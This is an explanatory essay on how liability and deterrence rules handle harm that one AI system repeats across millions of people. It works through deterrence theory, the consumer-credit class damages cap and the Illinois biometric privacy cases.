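# Liability for harm that one AI system repeats millions of times

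## What changes when one system repeats the same wrong

Liability is legal responsibility for harming someone or breaking a rule, and it usually means paying money. Courts and legislatures designed most liability rules for single events, such as a driver hitting a pedestrian or a shop overcharging a customer. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do the same small wrong to millions of people before anyone notices, because every copy runs the same model under the same company policy. If a billing assistant misreads a contract clause, it makes the same mistake for everyone who signed that contract.

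The law then tends to make the firm pay too little or too much. Hardly anyone sues over a loss of a few dollars, so when each victim has lost only that much, the firm pays almost nothing. But if a statute fixes a sum for every breach and someone manages to bring all the breaches into one case, the total is so large that judges, legislators or the parties themselves look for a way to cut it. Economists and lawyers worked out most of the theory of this problem decades ago for accidents and ordinary crime, and it applies to AI better than one might expect.

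### How the law prices one wrong

Most private claims for harm fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. The victim sues, and a defendant who loses pays damages. Ordinary damages are compensatory, meaning they should put the victim back where she was before the harm, so someone who lost $20 gets $20. Under strict liability, the injurer owes these damages for any harm the activity causes, while under the negligence rule, the injurer owes them only if it took too little care.

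In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence now called the Hand formula. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, observe that the amount of an activity can affect both sides of this comparison, since total losses grow with the activity and the cost of prevention may grow too. For software, the cost of prevention often barely grows. Repairing a faulty model costs much the same whether it serves ten thousand people or ten million, so a repair that would cost a small firm more than the expected harm can clearly be required of a large one.

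Deterrence is the effect of expected payments on how much care a firm takes. Compensation deters to some extent, but other payments are meant specifically to deter or punish. Courts in the United States may add punitive damages to compensation when a defendant behaved especially badly. A legislature may also set a per-violation amount, which is a fixed sum for each breach regardless of the actual loss. This is called a civil penalty if the state collects it in a non-criminal case, and statutory damages if the victim collects it without having to prove a loss. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar whom McKenna and Hartzog discuss, gives the American figures of $10,000 for each person wiretapped and around $40,000 for each child monitored without parental consent.

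It is hard to punish a company through damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Punitive Damages* that a large award against a corporation often adds no punishment for the employees who were at fault, and shareholders and customers bear the cost instead. That is a reason to judge the size of an award mainly by how it affects the firm's choices before the harm, and the theory gives a fairly exact answer about what that size should be.

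### The chance of getting away with it

A firm that cares about money takes a precaution when it costs less than the payment the firm expects to avoid. If the firm can prevent a $100 harm for $40 and would always have to pay the $100, it spends the $40. If only one victim in five collects the $100, the expected payment per harm is $20, and the firm saves money by letting the harm happen.

Let H be the harm, p the probability that the firm pays for it, and D the award when it does pay. The expected payment is p × D. For the firm to feel the whole harm, p × D must equal H, so the right award is

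D = H / p

If the harm H is $100 and the probability p of being held liable is one in five, the award should be $500. Jeremy Bentham had a version of this idea around 1800, and Gary Becker brought it into modern economics in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They also mention another ground, stripping people of the illicit gain from malicious acts. American punitive damages law emphasizes how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, neither of which appears in the formula.

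The formula also sets an upper limit on damages. When p is close to one, D should be close to H. A firm that is certain to pay $500 for each $100 of harm will spend up to $500 to prevent that harm, or will withdraw a product that was worth more to its customers than the harm it did.

### Ten million losses of $20

The standard example in this section is a hypothetical firm whose AI system makes the same error against 10 million people and costs each of them $20, or $200 million in all. A $60 million fix would have prevented the whole loss. The law sets liability at $1,000 per violation. The firm's net worth and yearly turnover are each $2 billion. Under the Hand formula, the firm should have bought the fix, because it would have cost $6 per person and prevented a loss of $20 per person.

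Whether the firm buys the fix depends on how many victims sue. Few people hire a lawyer over $20, and the $1,000 is meant to change that. Suppose 10,000 victims sue separately and each wins. The firm pays $10 million, but it saved $60 million by skipping the fix, so it comes out $50 million ahead. More than 60,000 people, or 0.6% of the victims, would have to sue for the fix to save the firm money. If each could recover only $20, more than 3 million would have to sue.

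Suppose instead that one lawsuit, called a class action, decides all 10 million claims together. It can go ahead only if the court allows it, a step called class certification. The bill is now $10 billion, fifty times the harm and five times the firm's net worth.

Under the formula, an award of $1,000 for a $20 harm, or fifty times the harm, is right when p is one in fifty, meaning that 200,000 of the 10 million victims sue. The firm then pays $200 million, which equals the total harm. So a legislature that sets $1,000 for a wrong of this kind has in effect assumed that 49 victims out of 50 will not sue. A class action brings p close to one but leaves the award at $1,000, so the firm still pays a multiplier meant to make up for missing plaintiffs when few are missing.

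Legislators seldom calculate damages this way, though, and they may want the $1,000 to cover a loss of privacy or dignity that the $20 leaves out. If the true harm to each person is $200, the class award is only five times too high. But it would be a coincidence if one fixed sum were right both for a law that few victims use and for a case that includes them all.

The total also depends on the unit of violation, meaning what the law counts as one breach. In the standard example the unit is a person, and the victims lose $200 million however violations are counted. If the law counted days instead, $1,000 per violation would come to $365,000 for an error that ran for a year. If it counted company decisions, a firm that had made one bad decision would owe $1,000.

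### Sums that nobody can collect

The formula behind the $10 billion bill ignores the fact that a firm cannot pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls an injurer judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full award, and shows that the part it cannot pay has no effect on its behavior. Someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 will treat it as liability of $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could cause billions in losses by running a nuclear plant. The utility may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety.

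Let x be spending on care, q(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss from an accident. The best x for society minimizes x + q(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than L minimizes x + q(x)y instead. Because the injurer can lose only y, it spends less on care than is best for society, and if y is small enough, it spends nothing.

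Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the injurer with $30,000, who might cause a $100,000 loss, can take a precaution that costs $5,000 and lowers the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected losses by $10,000. Under strict liability, it saves the injurer only 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so the injurer doesn't take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the liability altogether, which saves the injurer 20% of $30,000, or $6,000, so the injurer takes it. A clear standard of care can therefore lead firms to take precautions when strict liability would not.

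Insurance alone does not close the gap. If the same injurer bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else, so the injurer has little reason to buy it. Legislators can require people to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets before they take up a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that both requirements may improve decisions but shut out some parties with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to increase care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to reduce it when they cannot.

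The firm in the standard example has $2 billion, enough to pay for the harm ten times over, so it is judgment-proof only against the $10 billion award. If that award were certain, the firm would lose everything it has, and it would gladly spend $60 million to avoid that. The $8 billion that nobody can collect adds nothing to deterrence, and it would weaken deterrence if it made the award less likely.

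### Why a larger sum can deter less

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that where a court convicts only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. A mistaken conviction does more damage when the penalty is heavier, so jurors want to be surer before voting for it. Economists had long treated the size of a fine and the chance of conviction as two things that policymakers could set independently. Because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is nearly free, the cheapest policy seemed to be to look for offenders rarely and fine everyone convicted the maximum. In Andreoni's model, maximal penalties for every offense may encourage crime, which supports the old maxim that the penalty should fit the crime.

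Doubling a fine lowers the expected payment only if the chance of conviction falls by more than half. A much smaller fall is enough when the firm cannot pay the full sum. If F is the award, W is the firm's net worth and p(F) is the chance that a court imposes the award, the expected payment is p(F) multiplied by the smaller of F and W. Once F exceeds W, a larger award does not increase what the firm can pay, so any fall in p(F) lowers the expected payment.

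The best-known test of whether real courts behave this way comes from a setting with much harsher penalties. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied trials from 1772 to 1871 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. During this period England abolished the death penalty for one offense after another, so they could use a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in verdicts for offenses that had lost the death penalty with the change for offenses whose punishment had stayed the same, which cancels out trends common to all trials. They also studied the effect of the American Revolution, which from 1776 prevented England from shipping convicts to the American colonies, where it had been sending most of them. Here they compared verdicts before and after, which is a weaker design because anything else that changed in those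 years would also show up in the result.

Juries convicted more often once punishments became milder. *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that the chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points after the abolition of the death penalty and by about 5 points after the halt to penal transportation. Conviction rates stayed higher, so this was not a brief reaction to news of the reforms. *The Fall of Capital Punishment and the Rise of Prisons*, an earlier version of the study covering 1715 to 1900, concludes that policymakers often wrongly assume that the chance of conviction doesn't depend on the harshness of the penalty.

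A London juror deciding whether a thief should hang was in a very different position from an American judge adding up violations. Andreoni's mechanism also depends on the criminal standard of proof, while the plaintiff in most civil cases need only show that a claim is more likely true than not. On the other hand, a civil judge who finds a total absurd has more ways to avoid it than a juror had. The judge can refuse class certification, read the unit of violation narrowly, or reduce the sum afterwards, and a legislature can rewrite the statute. Civil courts have also openly based decisions on how large the liability would be. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of the economic loss rule, under which a defendant does not owe damages for purely financial harm unless it results from injury to a person or property. The usual defense of the rule is that liability would otherwise become unmanageable,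 which means a court can award nothing to any of the people harmed because there are so many of them. In a 1931 decision that courts still quote, New York's highest court warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Here is the standard example under several assumptions about how likely the firm is to pay.

| Award | Chance that the firm pays | Most it can pay | Expected payment | Does it buy the $60 million fix? |
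|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, from separate suits | 100% | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| $400 million | 50% | $400 million | $200 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| $10 billion | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | 2% | $2 billion | $40 million | No |

If a court imposes a $400 million award half the time, the firm expects to pay $200 million, which equals the harm it does. A $10 billion award with a 0.4% chance of being imposed is twenty-five times as large but deters the firm less, because the firm expects to pay only $40 million, which is less than the cost of fixing the system.

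The 2% figure is a strong assumption. The larger award deters less than the smaller one only if its chance drops below 10%, and the firm skips the fix only if that chance drops below 3%. Ending the death penalty shifted London juries' verdicts by 22 percentage points, whereas a fall from 50% to 3% is 47 points. The Old Bailey evidence therefore supports the direction of the argument but gives little support for an effect that large. A fall that steep would more plausibly come from several obstacles in a row. If the claim has to get through class certification, a trial, an appeal and pressure for a cheap settlement, and the prospect of a $10 billion award lowers the chance of success at each stage to 40%, the chance of the full award is about 2.6%. But failing at one stage need not mean that the firm pays nothing, and if a judge cut the award from $10 billion to $300 million, the fix would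 still be worth buying.

There is also a case for the very large threat, because managers lose their jobs when a company fails, and some will pay a good deal to remove even a 2% chance of ruin. The formula treats the firm as indifferent to risk, which is a fair approximation for shareholders with many other holdings but a poor one for a founder. It is hard to know how much this fear of ruin adds to the deterrent effect of the $10 billion award. It will add least at a company already close to failure, where the people in charge have little left to lose.

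### What AI adds

Banks and telephone companies were overcharging millions of customers by small amounts long before language models existed. AI widens the range of work in which this can happen. 5,000 human clerks make 5,000 somewhat different sets of mistakes, and they are slow and expensive, so only a large organization can wrong ten million people one at a time. When a model does the clerks' work, every instance of a wrong results from a single decision about the model's design or instructions, and another million instances cost almost nothing.

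Repetition makes deterrence easier in some ways. One group of people made the decision and one repair would undo it, so making that group pay can work well. A court that finds the design at fault has also settled most of what it needs to decide every victim's case. But the total owed still grows with the number of victims, even though the fault may be a brief lapse. A judge who sees it that way will find it hard to impose $10 billion, and victims with only $20 each at stake will rarely sue on their own.

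The errors also happen together. Suppose 10 million people each run a separate 1% risk of losing $20 in a year. About 100,000 of them will lose it, and the total will be roughly $2 million, with little variation from year to year. Now suppose there is a 1% risk each year that one model fails for all of them. The average annual loss is still $2 million, but the loss in any year is either nothing or $200 million. Losses that share a cause are correlated, which makes them harder to insure. A firm can also go years without a claim, and so without any sign that its precautions are too weak, and then owe the full amount at once.

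So far the harm has been one person's loss multiplied by the number of people. McKenna and Hartzog call this "scale is more" and contrast it with "scale is different", where new kinds of effects appear only once an activity passes a certain level. Their model is herd immunity, where vaccinating 80% of the people needed does not produce 80% of the immunity, because the effect exists only in the population and only past a threshold. They describe four ways in which scale can change the nature of a problem. It can spread the effects to people who had no part in the original activity, as when a firm uses patterns learned from one group's data to make predictions about others. It can create problems that did not exist in small numbers. It can upset earlier assumptions about harms and benefits. For example, a manipulative screen design that seemed a minor annoyance can turn out to make people distrust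 everything they see online. Finally, scale can change which remedies work.

Hiring is the clearest AI example. McKenna and Hartzog take it from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that an employer's arbitrary decision usually matters little morally, because different employers are arbitrary in different ways and a rejected applicant can try the next one. If all the employers adopt the same screening system, the applicant meets the same arbitrary choice everywhere and may lose a career. That loss is greater than the sum of the small harms each rejection would have caused on its own.

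Ohm makes a similar argument about penalties. A fixed sum for each victim treats a company twice as large as twice as harmful, but Ohm thinks the power and potential harm of the largest digital platforms grow faster than their size. Both this view and the worry that multiplied awards are too big can be right, despite the tension between them. In the standard example, each of 10 million people loses $20, so awarding each of them $1,000 overstates the harm fiftyfold. In the hiring case, the same multiplication might overstate or understate the harm, and nobody could tell which from the number of victims.

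McKenna and Hartzog think class actions address only the first kind of scale. Class actions add up the losses of the people in the class and need not account for anyone outside it. Where scale makes the harm different in kind, an injunction, a court order to change the system, may do more because it protects people the system has not yet reached. In such cases, the H in H/p is larger than the sum of the individual claims, so a firm that pays every claim in full still pays too little.

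## A cap on class damages: US consumer credit law since 1974

One of the earliest attempts to multiply per-violation damages across a large class was a lawsuit over a number missing from a credit card statement. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires American lenders to tell borrowers what their credit costs in a way that lets them compare offers. Congress wanted borrowers to help enforce the Act, so it let those who sued over a breach collect twice the finance charge, with a minimum of $100 and a maximum of $1,000, plus legal fees, without proving any loss.

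### The missing percentage

Chemical Bank in New York left the annual interest rate off card statements on which no interest had yet accrued. A cardholder named Ratner sued on behalf of everyone who had received such a statement, perhaps 130,000 people. Federal judge Marvin Frankel ruled that the omission broke the law, then had to decide whether to certify the class (*Ratner v. Chemical Bank New York Trust Co*, 1972). If he did, damages of $100 each would cost the bank about $13 million.

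Frankel worked out what the omission could have cost Ratner, who owed $191.58. If the statement had shown the bank's 18% rate and Ratner had then found another lender offering 6%, he would have saved 12% a year, or 1% for the one month affected, which comes to less than $2. Most card credit cost about 18% anyway, so Ratner probably lost nothing.

Frankel refused to certify the class. The federal rules allow a class action of this kind only if it is superior to the other available ways of deciding the dispute. He thought individual suits were already worth bringing because Congress had provided the $100 and the legal fees to make them so. He called the $13 million "a horrendous, possibly annihilating punishment" for a technical breach. The award was $100 for Ratner and about $20,000 for legal fees, or 15 cents for each cardholder affected.

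Frankel considered allowing a class in which each cardholder would recover only the loss they could prove. But both sides read the Act as ruling this out, because it set minimum liability at $100. That left a choice between paying one person and paying 130,000 people at least fifty times what each could have lost.

Many judges followed Frankel in refusing to allow class actions. The *Memorandum-Decision and Order* in *Brame v. Ray Bills Finance*, a later case about a small lender, lists such refusals in suits against two banks, the retailer Montgomery Ward and a health spa. The size of the penalty influenced these judges, as it does the jurors in Andreoni's model, but it affected their decisions on whether a suit could proceed as a class action, not on whether the defendant was liable.

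### What Congress capped

In 1974 Congress abolished the minimum payment for members of a class and let the court choose the total, up to $100,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever was less. It raised the fixed sum to $500,000 in 1976 and to $1 million in 2010, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Civil liability* section. The Code still set it at $1 million in March 2026. The court in *Brame* concluded from the congressional reports that Congress wanted to keep catastrophic judgments from driving small lenders out of business, but also wanted a ceiling high enough that lenders would still have a reason to comply.

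A class can now win statutory damages of up to 1 percent of the lender's net worth or $1 million, whichever is less. The limit is therefore $200,000 for a lender worth $20 million, and $1 million for any lender worth $100 million or more. When setting an award within the limit, the court must consider how often and how persistently the lender broke the rules, how many people it affected, what resources it has and whether it acted intentionally.

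The original wording limited the recovery in each class action, so several classes might have collected the maximum one after another. Congress prevented this in 1980 by applying a single limit to all class actions over "the same failure to comply". If one faulty model misstated the charges on ten million loans, a court could easily treat that as one failure.

In addition to the capped damages, class members can recover any actual loss they prove, and the lender pays their reasonable legal fees. For some mortgage breaches, the lender also owes the finance charges and fees that the borrower paid. The cap does not apply to people who sue alone, who can now recover $500 to $5,000 per violation on an ordinary credit card. If 2,000 cardholders each win the $500 minimum, the lender pays as much as it would under the largest possible capped award, so a lender that expects more suits than that has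 reason to prefer a class action.

The lender can also escape liability altogether in two ways that matter for automated systems. It owes nothing if it finds its own error, tells the borrower and corrects the account within 60 days, as long as the borrower has not already sued or complained in writing. It also has a defense if the breach was an unintentional error that occurred despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it, which brings the Act closer to a negligence rule. The Act's examples of such errors include computer malfunctions and programming errors, but not errors of legal judgment about what the Act requires. So a lender that had tested its AI system properly might owe nothing if the system got a figure wrong, but would have a weaker defense if the system misapplied the disclosure rules.

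Congress remained worried about class actions after it passed the cap. For four and a half months in 1995, Congress barred courts from certifying classes in certain disputes over refinanced mortgages. In some of these disputes, the lender had used the wrong model form to tell borrowers of their right to cancel. The cap does not limit what such cancellations cost the lender.

### Credit card receipts, where there is no cap

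The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which has no cap on class damages, provides the best argument for the cap. It forbids shops to print more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt, and sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful breach. Buhai's *Statutory Damages* (2018) describes a suit by customers against the restaurant chain Chuck E. Cheese. The class stood to win between $198 million and $1.98 billion, although the plaintiff admitted that she had suffered no harm and could point to none suffered by anyone else. The court refused to certify the class, much as Frankel had done.

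In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected that approach in *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema*. It reasoned that Congress had capped class damages in other laws but not in this one, and that judges should not add a cap themselves. Trial courts under its authority began certifying receipt cases as class actions. One of them certified a class against Toys "R" Us with $2.9 billion to $29 billion at stake, when the company's net worth was $117 million. The parties settled within a month. Buhai observes that a defendant in this position can hardly test whether such an award is constitutional, because it must first risk losing the company.

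Without a cap, the class may get nothing, or it may get a settlement that depends more on the defendant's fear of ruin than on the harm. Buhai recommends a cap for every statutory damages law that is likely to produce class actions. Several already have one. The U.S. Code's *15 USC 1693m*, on electronic payments, limits statutory damages in class actions to $500,000 or 1% of the defendant's net worth, and *15 USC 1691e*, on credit discrimination, sets the same limit for punitive damages in class actions.

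With a cap in place, a judge can no longer refuse a class because the total damages would destroy the lender, which was Frankel's most memorable objection. But the cap strengthens his other objection, that a class action is not the superior way to decide the dispute, because each member of a large class might receive only a few cents when someone suing alone could get $500.

### How the fixed sum shrank

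In 2010 Congress raised the cap from $500,000 to $1 million. US consumer prices had nearly quadrupled since 1976, so the cap would have had to rise to about $1.9 million to keep its value. Prices have risen by roughly another half since 2010, so today's cap is worth about a third of the 1976 one.

The growth of banks matters far more than inflation. After a series of mergers, Chemical Bank became JPMorgan Chase, which had about $345 billion in shareholders' equity at the end of 2024. One percent of that would be $3.45 billion, but the cap is $1 million, or 0.0003% of the bank's equity. Congress wrote the rule partly to protect small lenders, but it protects the largest ones most, since a lender worth $50 million can lose a full 1% of its net worth.

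The cap also means that once a lender reaches the limit, wronging another million borrowers adds nothing to its statutory damages. This is a serious defect where the wrong costs almost nothing to repeat. A maximum award of $1 million comes to $7.69 each for a class the size of Ratner's and 10 cents each for 10 million people.

Some legislators tried to reverse this design with *HR 1054*, a bill before the U.S. Congress in 2001 and 2002. It would have changed "the lesser of" to "the greater of" and replaced the $500,000 with a multiple of the maximum for one borrower. The bill did not become law. With no ceiling on that multiple, it could have brought back the totals that frightened judges in the early 1970s.

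There is little evidence on whether lenders complied better or worse under the cap. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1974 would not isolate its effect, because Congress also gave lenders a defense that year for following the regulator's rules in good faith, and in 1980 it lengthened the period for correcting errors from 15 days to 60. Public agencies also enforce the Act. The argument that the cap is too low for large banks therefore rests on arithmetic, and it assumes that fear of regulators or bad publicity does not deter those banks enough to compensate for the low cap.

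### Per plaintiff or per defendant?

A cap for AI companies would more likely be a percentage of revenue than a fixed sum, and a proposal on software security already provides a model. The *CSC Final Report* (2020) of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created, recommended making the company that puts a software or hardware product on the market liable when attackers exploit a flaw it knew about and did not fix within a reasonable time. The commission cited research finding that half of all disclosed flaws still had no patch after 438 days.

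Musser (2025) explains in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that the commission's legislative proposal limited liability to 15% of the developer's annual revenue but left it unclear whose claims counted toward the limit. If the limit applies to each plaintiff separately, it limits very little. Musser imagines a developer with 425 of the Fortune 500 companies as customers. If each can win up to 15% of the developer's annual revenue, the developer could owe 6,375% of that revenue.

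If the limit applies to the defendant as a whole, it controls the total, but victims have to compete for the money. The first few to win a final judgment may take all of it, so each victim has a reason to sue as early as possible, perhaps before knowing whether the flaw caused its loss. European caps on fines avoid this problem because only a few regulators can impose the fines. An ordinary class action does not solve it, because members may leave the class and sue separately, and the companies with the largest losses would gain the most by doing so.

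The consumer credit cap largely avoids the problem. Since 1980 it has clearly applied to the lender, and it does not limit compensation for actual losses, so a borrower with a large loss does not have to compete with other borrowers to recover it. But the cap avoids the problem only because it leaves the largest liabilities unlimited, and those are the ones that worry Musser. A faulty update reaches every customer at once, and the resulting business losses can exceed the developer's annual revenue within hours. Four companies hold more than half the market for the software that protects individual computers, so bankrupting one could leave its customers less secure.

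Musser suggests letting the developer combine all the lawsuits over one flaw into a single class action that nobody can leave. The court would divide a fund equal to a set percentage of the developer's annual profits. That would deal with the race, though how much deterrence remained would depend on the percentage. Congress has shown little interest in the underlying liability. Nextgov's *The Liability Plan to Hold Software Producers Accountable for Cybersecurity* (2020) reported that lawmakers had offered some of the commission's recommendations as amendments to the annual defense bill, but not the one on liability.

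### The standard example under a cap

In the standard example, the class would be entitled to $10 billion without a cap. The table compares several limits on that sum and leaves out actual losses and legal fees.

| Limit on the class's statutory damages | Most the firm pays | Per victim | More than the $60 million fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion, all it has | $200 | Yes |
| $1 million or 1% of net worth, whichever is less | $1 million | $0.10 | No |
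| The 1976 sum of $500,000, adjusted for inflation | About $2.9 million | $0.29 | No |
| 1% of net worth, with no fixed sum | $20 million | $2 | No |
| 15% of yearly turnover, for the firm as a whole | $300 million | $30 | Yes |

Under the present consumer credit rule, the firm saves $59 million by skipping the fix. Adjusting the cap for inflation would barely change this, and even if the fixed sum were removed, the percentage would have to exceed 3% before the fix cost less than the damages. Even 10,000 separate suits would cost the firm more than the class action does, at $10 million in total.

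A limit of 15% of turnover would be high enough, but only if the victims could recover under it. If they sued separately, the first 300,000 to win $1,000 each would use up the $300 million, and the other 9.7 million would get nothing. The firm would have the same reason to buy the fix however the money was divided. A bigger problem is that the commission's proposal, by Musser's account, covered economic damages only above $75,000. If each victim had to pass that threshold alone, nobody with a $20 loss could recover anything.

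With statutory damages capped at $1 million, deterrence depends on how many victims recover their actual losses. The fix saves the firm money only if at least about 3 million victims recover their $20. If all 10 million do, the firm pays $201 million plus legal fees, almost exactly the harm it did. That could well happen with a billing error, because the firm's own records show whom it overcharged and by how much.

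It is much less likely when the AI system gave bad information and the loss depends on what each person would otherwise have done. Ratner would have had to show that he would have looked for and found a cheaper lender. Senator William Proxmire told Congress in 1973 that Truth in Lending cases almost never involve actual damages, a remark Buhai cites to explain why Congress provided statutory damages. The Act at least gives borrowers a right to recover such losses. Musser (2025) points out in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that existing tort law mostly does not make software developers pay for purely economic harm. Where victims cannot prove their losses or have no right to claim them, a firm that did $200 million of harm would owe $1 million plus legal fees under this cap.

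## Damages for every scan: the Illinois biometric privacy law

Unlike Congress, which capped the total a class of borrowers could win, Illinois put no cap on damages under its biometric privacy law. Companies there fought instead over what counts as one violation. If an employer scans the same worker's fingerprint a thousand times without permission, a court might count one violation or a thousand. For the hamburger chain White Castle, that choice meant the difference between damages of about $9.5 million and more than $17 billion.

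The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of eyes, hands and faces. A company must tell people and get their written consent before collecting any of these, and it needs consent to pass the data on to anyone else. Individuals can sue over violations. The law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) gives the statutory damages as up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a victim need not show any loss beyond the violation.

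Complying is cheap because an employer mostly needs a signed form. Since 2024 the Act has expressly accepted electronic signatures, according to Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026). An expected payment of even a few dollars per worker should have been enough to make employers hand out the forms.

### White Castle's fingerprint scanner

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant in Illinois, where she had worked since 2004. She had to scan her finger to open her work computer or see her pay stub, and the system sent each scan to an outside company that checked the match. She alleged that White Castle first asked for her consent in 2018, ten years after the Act took effect.

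The dispute was initially over whether Cothron's 2018 lawsuit came too late. White Castle argued that it did, because any claim arose at her first scan after the Act passed. If every scan gave rise to a new claim, she could still sue over the recent ones. The federal appeals court hearing the case asked the Illinois Supreme Court which reading was right. In February 2023, two weeks after deciding that plaintiffs have five years to sue under the Act, the state court ruled four to three that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission.

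According to the Federalist Society's *Biometric Privacy Ruling at Illinois Supreme Court Could Cost White Castle Billions* (2023), the majority reasoned that a company can "collect" or "capture" something more than once in the ordinary meaning of those words. White Castle could not explain how its system checked a finger without capturing the print each time. The majority also thought that a company would have little reason to start complying if violations after the first cost it nothing. White Castle had estimated that damages for as many as 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The majority replied that courts must apply clear language even when the results are "harsh, unjust, absurd, or unwise", and invited the legislature to reconsider. It added that damages appeared to be discretionary, so a trial judge could award less than the maximum.

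Justice David Overstreet, writing for the dissenters, argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, when the company first obtains it, because later scans of the same finger give the company nothing new. He compared this to telling a friend your middle name, which is a disclosure only the first time. He also warned that counting each scan as a separate violation would reward workers for delaying a lawsuit while the damages grew, and could lead to "annihilative liability" for businesses.

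Both sides argued about incentives after the first scan. A worker who scans a finger four times a day adds $4,000 to her claim for each day she waits to sue, at the lower rate of $1,000 per scan. Her gain from waiting is limited, because after five years the oldest scans drop out of the claim as fast as new ones are added, and a colleague may sue first. The majority was right that a company needs a reason to stop, but counting scans gives it one only while it still has assets to lose. An employer with 50 such workers adds $200,000 in liability a day. If the business is worth $2 million, it is insolvent on paper after ten working days, and by Shavell's reasoning about judgment-proof firms, the eleventh day of scans does not increase what it can be made to pay.

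White Castle asked the court to rehear the case, and in July 2023 the court refused. Overstreet dissented again, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, republished the opinion as *Latrina Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). The dissent describes an employer with 100 workers who gets signed forms from 95 of them and lets the other five use the time clock for a week before they sign. That employer could owe $100,000. Overstreet's more lasting complaint was about the discretion the majority gave trial judges. The majority had told them they could award less, and had mentioned compensating victims and deterring violations without destroying the business, but it gave no standard for deciding which companies pay nothing and which are ruined. One possible standard is the formula from deterrence theory, which divides the harm by the chance of having to pay. Without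 any standard, a company cannot estimate its expected payment when it decides how careful to be.

### What the defendants paid

A jury had already reached a verdict under the Act in *Rogers v. BNSF*, a suit by truck drivers whose fingerprints the BNSF railway had collected. In October 2022, the jury found that BNSF had recklessly or intentionally violated the Act 45,600 times, once for each driver in the class. The judge multiplied that number by $5,000 and ordered BNSF to pay $228 million. The drivers' lawyers asked the judge to count 136,800 violations instead, which would have tripled the award to $684 million.

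The Cothron ruling helped BNSF. If damages were discretionary, the $5,000 was not automatic, and a jury should decide the amount. In June 2023 the trial judge vacated the $228 million and ordered a new trial on damages alone. The parties settled instead, for a reported $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver. White Castle reportedly settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, which is roughly $1,000 per worker and less than a thousandth of the $17 billion.

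Both settlements are in the range that counting people rather than scans would produce, though the threat of per-scan damages may still have pushed them up. In *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon complains that after Cothron, plaintiffs' lawyers often used the prospect of ruinous damages to inflate their demands, especially as class certification or trial approached. The firm defends companies in such cases, but its account fits what happened to Toys "R" Us over its credit card receipts. Two settlements are too few to show how much the threat added.

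### One recovery per person

The Illinois legislature amended the law at the court's invitation. The amendment, in force since August 2, 2024, treats repeated collection of the same biometric data from the same person as a single violation, for which the victim can have "at most, one recovery". The same rule applies to repeated disclosure.

ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* describes the new unit as one recovery per person and per method of collection. A company that scans a worker's finger at the door and her face at the computer may therefore owe her two recoveries. The amendment's sentence on disclosure treats repeated transmissions "to the same recipient" as one violation, so sending the data to three contractors may count as three. A court may eventually have to decide whether a new version of a face-recognition model counts as a new method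 of collection.

The legislature did not say whether the amendment covered lawsuits already under way. Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers filed a surge of new suits between the legislature's vote in May 2024 and the governor's signature in August. Most trial judges who considered the question then sided with the plaintiffs, including one who had first ruled for the employer in a case called *Gregg*. When three such cases reached the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, a judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences" depended on how the court labeled the change, according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

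The label mattered because Illinois courts apply procedural changes to pending cases but generally not substantive ones. On April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the Seventh Circuit held that the amendment was procedural and so applied to pending cases. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*. The legislature had rewritten the section on what victims can recover but not the section on what companies must do, and Illinois law treats a change in remedies as procedural. Victims had also never had a right to a particular sum that the amendment could take away, since judges could probably award less than the maximum or nothing at all. The majority's remark about discretion in *Cothron*, which had already led to the truck drivers losing their verdict, thus helped end per-scan damages in these older cases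 too.

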